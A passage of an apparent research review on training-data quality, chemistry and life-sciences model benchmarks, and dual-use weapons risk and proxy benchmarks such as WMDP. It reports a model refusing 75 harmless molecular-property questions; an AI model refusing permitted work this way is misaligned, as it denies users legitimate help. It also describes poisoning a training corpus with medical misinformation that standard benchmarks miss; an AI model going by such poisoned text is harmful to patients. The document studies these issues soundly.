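Using a larger generator made little difference. With the mathematical format, the score was 13.8 for a generator with 270 million parameters, 15.3 for one with 1 billion and 14.8 for one with 27 billion. Repeating runs with different random starting points changed scores by about 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the last two results are close to equal. The variety of the generated text mattered more. Qwen 3, with 1.7 billion parameters, followed the mathematical instruction perfectly, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample began with the same heading. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its text was more varied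 and produced better models when used for training.

Rewriting also made poor pages useful for training. A model trained half on highly rated pages and half on tutorials made from the worst-rated pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for a model trained only on highly rated pages. Developers could therefore rewrite badly written pages on unusual subjects instead of discarding them. Original text still helped, however, as models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for those also trained on web pages. Much of the lost ability was in everyday language and common sense.

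Format probably explains part of these gains too. Tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM, but lowered it from 9.3 to 7.7 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text. Leaked test material does not seem to be the cause, because the rewritten text contained fewer contaminated documents per billion tokens than its source (735 against 841). Niklaus and colleagues distinguish general data quality from a fit with benchmark formats, and found that a well-formatted answer could still contain wrong arithmetic. For a chemistry model, rewriting could state a documented melting point in several useful ways, but it could not supply one missing from the source, and errors by the generator could introduce a false one.

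### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant documents in the training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 65% of those that had around 10,000.

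This correlation could arise because commonly discussed facts are easier in other ways. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to some questions from a corpus and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model's accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the trend implied that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to close the gap through size alone. Retrieving a relevant document helped far more.

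In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training corpora of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They controlled how often each text appeared, repeating some many times, and compared these models with others trained without the insertions. Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appeared once was easier to recover when the corpus was smaller. They measured recall of particular texts, not the ability to answer questions about them.

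Both results favour specialised corpora. An obscure compound may appear in three papers among trillions of tokens of web text. Continued pretraining on a few billion tokens of chemistry makes those papers a much larger share of the text the model trains on, even if their errors are left uncorrected.

### False text and junk text

False text in the training data is the most direct threat to accuracy, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small parts of a training corpus with invented medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). In one experiment they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. Reviewers judged that the resulting 4-billion-parameter model produced harmful medical statements 4.8% more often than a model trained on the unaltered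 corpus.

The corrupted models matched the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. This is not surprising when the corrupted topic is narrow, because a broad multiple-choice exam contains few questions on it. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' output against a structured database of medical relationships. Their models were small by current standards and the falsehoods were concentrated on chosen subjects, so the 0.001% figure does not estimate the effect of ordinary misprints.

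Ordinary web text seems to contain few direct contradictions of textbook facts. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. They found an average of 2.03 supporting and 0.14 refuting pages per question for astronomy, and 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics. This was a brief check on four school or university subjects, and most of the pages neither supported nor refuted the answer. It does not show that the same holds for a rare compound, where the only page may be wrong.

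Meaningless text does much less harm, at least to large models. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and added either strings of random letters or web pages with their words in random order. A model with 15 million parameters became worse. Models with 330 million parameters performed almost as well with random strings added as without them, and most of the mixtures with shuffled pages eventually gave better results than the original text alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so "France" and "Paris" remain associated. The experiment measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether they answered factual questions correctly.

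Low-grade social media posts did more damage in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers continued pretraining four finished models on posts from X (formerly Twitter) that were either short and highly popular or sensational and superficial, then repeated the instruction training. As the share of popular short posts rose from 0% to 100%, Llama 3 8B's score on difficult school science questions, with written reasoning, fell from 74.9% to 57.2%. The most common fault was skipped reasoning steps. Further training on clean text only partly repaired the loss.

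The two junk experiments are consistent with each other. Mohri and colleagues added junk to a fixed amount of ordinary text and trained long enough to learn from both, while Xing and colleagues replaced good text with junk in the last stage of pretraining. A developer who continues pretraining a finished model on a poorly chosen corpus is closer to the situation tested by Xing and colleagues. Their term "brain rot" is only a label for lower test scores and changed answers, since they did not compare the models with human brains.

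### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Correct text can also increase hallucination if a model is trained on it at the wrong stage. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, whose parameter count Google has not published. They asked the model each question repeatedly to see whether it already knew the answer. They then fine-tuned copies on equally large sets of questions and correct answers, varying the share of facts the model didn't know.

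The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The result agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on invented people.

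Gekhman and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining, and that examples beyond that knowledge teach it to answer without a basis. They tested only short factual questions on one model, so their results don't show whether the same happens with long chemistry explanations. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning a chatbot on thousands of expert-written answers about obscure compounds could make it less reliable, even if the answers are accurate. Putting the underlying documents into continued pretraining or a searchable library is probably safer.

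### Where more quality stops helping

The value of filtering depends on how much computing power the developer can use. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Filtered text was better for small models or short training runs. The unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters that trained for long enough, with repeated passes over the same text. Smaller models lacked the capacity to learn from the poor pages without getting worse elsewhere.

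The advantage of unfiltered text took longer to appear in larger samples. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat a standard filter after about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, but took about ten passes with a 10-billion-token sample. By extrapolation, the whole 240-trillion-token collection would require around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimated pretraining compute of the largest current models. Filtering general web text should therefore remain worthwhile for some time. The entire literature of a specialised field, however, may amount to only a few billion tokens, a scale at which long training on everything is practical. Unfiltered text could plausibly do better there, but this is unproven because the study did not include a chemistry corpus. The study also measured loss on general and educational text, and that loss can improve while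 a model's knowledge of one subject stays the same.

Even with a fixed training budget, the highest-scoring text is not always the best. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, scored documents on 11 qualities, including factual accuracy, depth and grammar. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. When they combined the scores into a single average, the top 100 billion tokens gave 60.0% on five benchmarks, while a random sample of the top 700 billion gave 62.3%. A random sample of the whole collection gave 63.2%. (These averages come from the individual test scores, because some of the published averages do not match them.)

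The best-scoring documents resembled one another, so the model saw a narrower range of material. He and colleagues then separated the 11 scores into independent scales and took the best documents on each of four scales. This more varied selection raised the average to 66.3%. Selecting only the high-quality part of the collection gave 63.4%, almost the same as random sampling, possibly because the whole collection had already been heavily filtered.

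Accuracy therefore rises steeply with data quality at first and then levels off. Removing garbled and empty pages helps most when the computing budget is limited, the raw text is poor and the model is small, since larger models are less affected by meaningless text. Once those pages are gone, stricter quality scoring gains little and can lower accuracy, especially when it removes whole kinds of document.

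Coverage matters more than cleanliness for rare technical facts. A slightly garbled paper with the only published value for a compound helps a chemistry model more than another polished page on benzoic acid, provided that the value is legible and correct. Gains from correctness do not level off in the same way, because a few false documents can change a model's answers on a narrow subject without visibly affecting a general benchmark. A developer of a specialised model gains most by collecting the field's literature broadly and repairing damaged pages, then checking the facts that few documents mention, and only then using scores to choose between good pages.

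## How accurate chemistry and physics models are

Experiments that vary the training text mostly test small models on general knowledge. Chemistry benchmarks test finished models, including ones that chemists use now, and a few compare a specialised model with the general model its developers started from. These comparisons are more informative because a chemistry model can beat an older chatbot and still be less reliable than its own base model, which would mean the extra training made it worse.

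Most of these tests present a molecule as a line of text. The most common notation, SMILES, uses letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and digits for rings, so ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written as CCO.

### Reading a molecule and predicting a reaction

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) separately measured how well 13 models from six developers read chemical structures and judge whether a reaction will work. All three authors work for Onepot AI, which is building an automated laboratory to make small molecules.

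The first test, ChemAbacus, has 800 questions about molecules from a public database. In 100 of them, the model must identify functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. In the other 700, it must give a number, such as the molecule's weight, how many rings it has, or an estimate of how well it dissolves in fat compared with water. The models could not use software tools. Counts had to be exact, but calculated values could be slightly off (within 1% for the weight).

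Twelve of the 13 models scored between 79% and 96% at their best setting. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 49%, but it is a small model and Wang and colleagues ran it only at low reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 96.4%, but only because Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 refused 75 questions at high effort, although they were only about properties like those above.

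The second test, SynthBench, uses unpublished results from the company's laboratory. For each of eight common reaction types, Wang and colleagues collected 40 reactions that had produced the intended molecule and 40 that had failed. They gave 12 of the models the ingredients, the target molecule and the conditions, and asked whether the reaction had worked. Guessing would score 50%. They also used the company's internal data to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that weighs a few features of each reaction.

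The table shows the percentage of correct answers at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies.

| Model | Molecular properties, low | Molecular properties, high | Reaction outcomes, low | Reaction outcomes, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.0 | 95.9 | 65 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 92.5 | 56 | 53 |
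| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6 | 86.5 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-Rosalind (specialised) | 80.6 | 88.5 | 52 | 52 |
| Logistic regression | not tested | not tested | 76 | 76 |

The regression has no effort setting, so its single score appears twice. It beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Claude Opus 5 beat it on the eighth by 70% to 68%, a difference of one or two answers out of 80 reactions.

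In a harder task, the models saw two attempts at the same reaction that differed only in the catalyst, and had to pick the one that had worked. No model did significantly better than chance. However, the test had only 95 pairs, so a model that was guessing could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The test would usually fail to detect a slight real ability, such as being right 57% of the time.

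### Why more reasoning did not help

Higher effort raised the molecular-property score of every model in the table by 2.5 to 8 points, but changed scores on reaction outcomes little. The declines for Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 are probably noise, since chance alone moves a score on 640 reactions by about two points in either direction.

The two tests differ in where the answer comes from. A molecule's weight follows from its structure, which the question gives, so a model that works more carefully makes fewer mistakes. Whether a reaction succeeds depends on many interacting details that the question doesn't settle. Wang and colleagues argue that people generally can't work out such outcomes from first principles, as they can in mathematics or programming. Chemists judge them partly by remembering what happened with similar molecules. Reasoning can't recover results missing from the training data,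 just as it can't recover a missing birthday.

One likely gap in the training data is failed experiments. Chemists publish reactions that worked far more often than reactions that didn't, so papers and patents contain few examples of methods failing. The results fit this explanation, because most models predicted success too often. On one reaction type, all three OpenAI models scored exactly 50% at every effort setting, the score a model would get by answering "yes" every time.

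Missing data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Claude Opus models were not over-optimistic, and they scored up to 13 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies presumably train on much of the same public chemistry, so later training or the way a model weighs evidence must also matter. Wang and colleagues did not test the missing-data explanation directly, for example by giving a language model some of the laboratory's past results and measuring whether its predictions improved.

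The comparison also favours the regression, which was trained on the same company's data, while the language models had no results from that laboratory. Some of the regression's lead may come from patterns specific to that company's equipment, since a reaction that fails on its robots might work elsewhere. Onepot AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that language models need private experimental data. The test questions are proprietary, although keeping them private prevents contamination, which is a problem for chemistry benchmarks built from public databases.

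The result is still fairly strong evidence that skill with molecules on paper doesn't guarantee good judgement about experiments. The same models scored around 90% on the first test and between 50% and 65% on the second. The first score matters more to a student checking homework, while the second matters more to anyone planning laboratory work.

### Chemistry models against their base models

If a lack of chemistry data limits a model's accuracy, extra chemistry training should improve it. The evidence from open-weight models is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training.

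The clearest gains come from models trained for one narrow task, such as retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that could make it. The usual test is *USPTO-50K*, a collection of reactions from US patents. *RxnNano* (2026) reports that a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave the recorded answer as its first choice for 69.8% to 75.1% of the molecules, depending on the set-up. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, did so for 8.6% to 12.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task did so for 59.0%.

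These scores probably overstate how useful such models are in a laboratory. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) point out in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that a model can do well on patent data by learning common historical reactions, without being able to handle new ones. They regard a new experiment as a different level of evidence. One of their examples is Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. Chemists used it with optimisation software to develop a previously unreported reaction, and found suitable conditions within 15 experiments. The software took in the result of each run, so the system was acquiring the kind of local data that the models in SynthBench lacked. Because the whole system produced this result, it doesn't show how well Chemma would have done alone.

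Broader chemistry fine-tuning gives smaller gains. One openly documented example is ECNU-ChemGPT, built from Qwen2, a general open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that ECNU-ChemGPT scored 83.33 on university-level chemistry questions, against 79.17 for Qwen2. ECNU-ChemGPT also improved at the other levels of chemistry and kept its skill in school mathematics, but its general reasoning did not improve. The university-level gain could be as small as one question, since 19 and 20 right answers out of 24 would give these scores.

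On tests unlike their training material, chemistry models often do worse than the models they came from. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, tested 27 general and 11 chemistry-specialised open-weight models on 5,111 questions that a program could mark exactly. Some questions asked for counts of features in a molecule. Others asked for the positions of the atoms that make up a feature, to check whether a correct count was luck. The rest asked for a new molecule that met stated requirements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two general models and the three best chemistry models.

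| Model | Parameters | Overall | Counting | Locating atoms | Designing a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (general) | 120 billion | 47.5 | 46.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (general) | 20 billion | 35.7 | 39.1 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| ChemDFM-R (chemistry) | 14 billion | 8.7 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Ether0 (chemistry) | 24 billion | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| TxGemma (chemistry) | 27 billion | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

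Size doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller GPT-OSS model has fewer parameters than Ether0 and scored more than five times as high. However, both GPT-OSS models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and general models have improved so quickly that a chemistry model built on a slightly older base starts at a disadvantage. Bartmann and colleagues therefore also compared each chemistry model with the base model it was built on. Chemistry training generally lowered scores, and only ChemDFM-R improved slightly.

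Part of the specialised models' decline was unrelated to chemistry. They gave an answer of the required type, such as a whole number for a count, 18 percentage points less often on average than their base models did, apparently because training on thousands of similar examples had made them worse at following new instructions. *IKnow* reports the same weakness after continued pretraining of finished chatbots. The benefit of specialised training can also be narrow. Ether0, whose training had included designing molecules to meet requirements, did far better on that task than on locating atoms, where it was almost always wrong.

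A model's accuracy also depends on the notation used for the molecule. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) gave 16 models the same molecules in nine notations. The chemistry-specialised models did well with SMILES but much worse with formats that list every atom and bond explicitly. General models were also sensitive to notation. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly counted one type of hydrogen-bonding site 30% of the time from SMILES and 79% of the time from an explicit list. A test that used only SMILES would therefore underestimate Qwen3-4B on this task and overestimate a chemistry model that has learned SMILES patterns.

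*RxnOptBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the reaction conditions that worked best according to tables of published results. When several conditions varied together, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 36.8% of the time. ChemLLM, an early chemistry-tuned chatbot, was right 20.7% of the time, and on a second measure that gives partial credit it scored 0.545, against 0.540 for random choice. ChemLLM dates from 2024, so this comparison mixes the effect of chemistry training with two years of general progress. It is good evidence that specialisation doesn't make an old model competitive with newer ones, but it shows little about how chemistry training would affect a new model.

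*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) suggests why the benefits are limited. After fine-tuning on molecular properties and reactions, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model learned to write correctly formed structures more easily than chemically possible ones, and had the most difficulty with feasible syntheses. It still made mistakes about how atoms are arranged in three dimensions and sometimes invented references. This pattern agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

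### GPT-Rosalind and its general counterpart

Most of the open chemistry models above started from small or ageing base models, so their results may understate what specialisation can do. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time and one of the strongest general models available. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), it trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "incrementally" from that model on additional life-sciences data. It also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and offers it only to approved organisations.

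The most useful comparison is OpenAI's Labwork Bench test, which measures whether a model can connect a change in a real laboratory protocol to the result of the experiment, a skill that scientists need for troubleshooting. The protocols are unpublished, so neither model could have memorised them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and the specialised model also used fewer tokens. The extra training removed about a sixth of the general model's errors, but the specialised model still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

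OpenAI wrote, ran and marked this test itself, and no outside group can check the questions. The models also differ in refusal training, so if GPT-5.5 declined some of the protocol questions, part of the 7.4-point gap would reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

The first GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, had more uneven results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills such as finding literature and designing protocols. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, a standard laboratory technique. OpenAI also had the model predict the function of unpublished RNA sequences, and the best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. Taking the best of ten makes this hard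 to compare with a single attempt by a person.

In tests outside OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-Rosalind had no overall advantage over GPT-5.5 in chemistry. At high effort, GPT-Rosalind scored 88.5% on molecular properties and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%. GPT-Rosalind was better at identifying functional groups (96% to 93%) and counting rotatable bonds (80% to 70%), but worse on questions that needed more arithmetic and on counting hydrogen-bonding sites. Both models were close to chance at predicting reactions. GPT-Rosalind cost about half as much per question at high effort, roughly 10 cents against 21, which fits OpenAI's claim that it uses fewer tokens.

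These findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI added life-sciences data and reports its clearest gains in biological laboratory work, while SynthBench tests organic reactions on unpublished data. Still, OpenAI lists medicinal chemistry and retrosynthesis among the skills it designed the model to improve, so the near-chance score on reactions is somewhat surprising. Wang and colleagues do not say which version of GPT-Rosalind they used. If it was the April version, GPT-5.5 was probably not its base model, and the comparison would be weaker evidence about the effect of specialised training.

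The results for GPT-Rosalind and the open models both show that training on a field improves a model mainly on tasks close to the new data. A model trained on biological data may become better at troubleshooting biological protocols without improving at predicting organic reactions, even though a layperson would call both laboratory science.

### Retrieval and tools instead of more training

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and give it documents or software. Exler, Raimann and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction*, compared several such arrangements on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions in nine categories, including analytical chemistry and chemical safety. (Kumar and colleagues warn that the developers of ChemLLM gave the same name to a different benchmark, so two "ChemBench" scores may not be comparable.)

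Exler and colleagues, all at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1. In the retrieval set-up, the model wrote search queries for a library of scientific papers and could convert SMILES notation into ordinary chemical names, then answered using the results. In the reasoning set-up, it drafted and criticised its own analysis for five rounds before answering. Other set-ups combined the two or used several copies of a smaller model.

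The best method depended on the model. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, did best with retrieval and one round of reasoning, which raised its score by an average of 8% per category. Its analytical chemistry score rose by 75%, but its inorganic chemistry score fell by 5%. Llama 3 did worst with repeated self-criticism and no documents. DeepSeek R1 did better without the documents. Exler and colleagues suggest that it already had more knowledge or that it used its search results poorly, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

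The reported gains for DeepSeek R1 are much larger, at 120% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 122% for the 70-billion one. But the baseline was plain Llama 3, so these figures combine the effect of a better model with the effect of a better set-up. They are also averages of percentage changes, which exaggerate progress in categories with low starting scores. For example, a rise from 10% to 30% correct counts as a 200% gain, while a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 33%.

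Changing the set-up does not always make up for a smaller model's lower accuracy. DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion parameters scored at least 31% below the Llama 3 baseline in every set-up, because it lacked the knowledge to write good queries or judge the results. Scores in the "Toxicity and Safety" category were also poor, and no set-up improved them much. This is worrying because students and other honest users may rely on those answers to avoid accidents.

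Exler and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model and list that comparison as future work, so their study doesn't show whether fine-tuning or retrieval improves a chemistry chatbot more. ECNU-ChemGPT gained about 4 points on university-level questions and Llama 3 gained 8% on average, but these results come from different tests and different models, so their similar size means little.

Free chemistry software can compute nearly everything in ChemAbacus and MolecularIQ exactly, and both used such software to produce their correct answers. A chatbot with access to this software doesn't need to be able to count rings. It only has to recognise when to call the software and copy the structure correctly. For these questions, it is clear even without a direct comparison that training a model to do the calculations without the software is a poor use of data.

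Software cannot do the same for reaction outcomes unless somebody has measured similar reactions. If a laboratory has such records, a small statistical model trained on them may be the best tool to connect to a chatbot, since the logistic regression in SynthBench beat every chatbot while using almost no computing power. Wang and colleagues recommend combining language models with private data, models of specific reactions and feedback from experiments. The resulting system's accuracy would depend at least as much on the laboratory's records as on the chatbot.

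### Physics and nuclear science

There is much less evidence about specialised physics models. None of the specialised models above focuses on physics, and their tests consist of questions about molecules and biological experiments. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5's abilities outside biology as comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and gives no separate results for them.

General benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA include physics questions, but they measure how well a model handles exam problems and are open to the contamination that Godey and colleagues found. They don't show whether extra physics training makes a model more reliable, because that requires comparing a physics model with its base model on new questions.

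The chemistry results suggest what such a test might find, although this is only an inference. Many physics problems resemble the ChemAbacus questions, because the answer follows from the numbers given and a known law. More reasoning effort should help there, and a calculator should help more. Specialised training would probably add little for a strong general model, whose training data already includes Ohm's law in thousands of documents. Questions about how a particular detector or vacuum pump will behave are more like the SynthBench questions. The answers depend on measurements and operators' experience, much of which never reaches a public corpus.

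Physicists have measured and tabulated the half-lives of thousands of isotopes, so a chatbot can look them up instead of recalling them, and errors are easy to check. Governments classify much of the engineering knowledge about nuclear weapons, so a model trained on public text should have large gaps there, and cleaning or enlarging the public corpus would not fill them. A public benchmark cannot measure those gaps well, because its writers would need the classified answers to mark it. A high score on nuclear physics questions is therefore evidence of textbook knowledge, but only weak evidence of anything beyond it.

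## Why a specialised model could be dangerous, and what knowledge tests show

Specialised training improves a model mainly on tasks close to its new data. If those included the tasks that stop most people from making a weapon, the model would help a person planning harm. Several organisations have argued parts of the case that this could happen, and there are serious objections to it.

### The argument for danger

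The accuracy that developers want for honest users could also help people who intend harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that in OpenAI's own tests the first GPT-Rosalind beat the company's earlier general models in all five categories, with the largest gains in chemistry and experiment design. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, connects this kind of improvement to misuse. It argues that a model with strong scientific reasoning can bring together knowledge from scattered sources and explain it in plain language, which would otherwise take a person years of training.

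Textbooks describe how a procedure should go but contain little about what to do when it goes wrong. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites expert predictions, rather than measurements, that practical troubleshooting help would give novices significant uplift, while better scientific knowledge would give them only moderate uplift.

A calculation shows why the experts may be right. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and each attempt at a step works half the time. Someone who can't tell when a step has failed will get the procedure right about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Someone who recognises each failure and repeats the step will need two attempts per step on average, or 20 in total. A chatbot that can diagnose failures could therefore help a novice much more than one that only makes the written steps slightly more accurate. The calculation assumes that the person notices each failure immediately,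 has enough material to try again, and does no damage with a failed attempt.

Specialised models may also refuse fewer requests. Biologists and chemists ask questions that a general chatbot may treat as dangerous, and a model that refuses those questions is of little use in a laboratory. OpenAI loosened the refusals of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. It says it restricts access because some of the model's abilities are dual-use.

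The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in 2026. The paper describes AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) coordinating several specialised biological programs, from planning through to laboratory automation. These programs used to need a trained operator. If an agent can run them, a person without that training might be able to use them too.

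### Public information, materials and skill

A specialised model could add to the danger even if most of the information is already public, because finding a paper and applying it are different things. A search engine doesn't show readers which of five conflicting accounts to believe, or why their own attempt failed. The opposing argument is that a model trained on public text can only recombine what somebody has published, and a determined person can find the same papers by searching. Shanghai AI Laboratory itself notes that earlier studies found no significant uplift from several models when the comparison group had the internet.

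A stronger objection is that the real obstacles are materials, equipment and hands-on skill. No chatbot can supply a controlled chemical or a working laboratory. Alampara and colleagues point out that many chemistry experiments also depend on "hidden variables", conditions that nobody records because nobody knows they matter. One example is seasonal change in a laboratory's air, which chemists mention, if at all, only in private conversation. A model can't learn such things from published text. The assumptions behind the calculation above also hold less well for dangerous materials, because governments restrict many of them and a failed attempt may injure the person who makes it.

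Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks, which may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case is good evidence that some people acquire practical skill without a conventional scientific career, but weaker evidence about AI, because he did it years before chatbots existed. It suggests that the barrier is lower than many assume, but does not show how much a chatbot would lower it further.

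Another objection is that specialised models add little to what general models already offer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judges the Beam model's contribution to biological-weapons capability immaterial because existing open-weight models were already as capable. This reasoning is sound for one release. But if every developer applies it, each new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small additions can amount to a large one that no single assessment counted.

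### A drug-design program turned towards toxicity

The best-known demonstration of a specialised model's dual use came in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on an experiment they had run for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their software proposed new drug molecules and normally marked down any it predicted to be toxic. For the experiment, they made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical warfare agents and others apparently new.

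The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a statistical model's prediction. A list of structures also doesn't include instructions for obtaining or handling a substance. Since governments and chemists have known of highly toxic agents for decades, a shortage of candidates probably never held back would-be attackers.

The program was not a chatbot either, and experts in drug design operated it. The demonstration showed that skilled people can quickly make a tool built for a beneficial purpose serve a harmful one with a small change. It gave no evidence about whether novices could do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about agents applies here, because an agent that could operate such software would remove the need for one of the skills the 2022 experiment relied on.

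### How a proxy benchmark works

Publishing questions that directly test whether a model knows how to make a weapon would spread the information, and if the developer keeps them secret, nobody else can check the results. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, whose questions are harmless in themselves but close enough to dangerous subjects that a good score might indicate dangerous knowledge.

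A locksmithing exam would be a rough proxy for skill at burglary in the same way. Someone who fails it probably can't pick a lock, but someone who passes may not be able to either, and most people who pass don't want to commit burglary.

The most widely used example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover prerequisites for hazardous knowledge, separate components of it, and closely related topics. The developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publication. They designed the benchmark partly to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which should lower its WMDP score without lowering its scores on general tests.

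Later work usually uses a shorter version of WMDP with 3,668 questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. WMDP has no physics or nuclear section, so it provides no evidence about specialised physics models.

Testers can ask the model to write its answer to each question, in which case it may refuse, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the four options and count the most probable one as its answer, as Beam's developers did. The second method measures knowledge more cleanly because the model can't refuse, but it doesn't show what the model would tell a user.

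### Chemistry scores above the expert baseline

Shanghai AI Laboratory gave WMDP and several other tests to 18 models released up to July 2025, and ran some of them both with and without written reasoning. All of them scored above the human expert baseline of 43.3% on the chemistry questions. Scores ranged from 53.2%, for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to 79.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

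The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. The last column comes from BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find a critical mistake planted in a biological laboratory protocol.

| Model | Chemistry (WMDP) | Biology (WMDP) | Finding mistakes in protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 43.3 | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| o4-mini | 71.8 | 87.7 | 45.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no written reasoning) | 64.7 | 83.0 | 44.6 |
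| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4 | 85.2 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 | 84.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7 | 83.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.7 | 73.5 | 8.9 |

The laboratory concluded that hazardous chemical knowledge "could be readily accessible" in current models. Most models also crossed its early-warning line for chemistry. That line combines three knowledge tests with two measures of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so a model with ordinary knowledge can cross it by refusing too few of them. In its more cautious overall finding, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached the warning zone for biological and chemical risk, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before making further claims.

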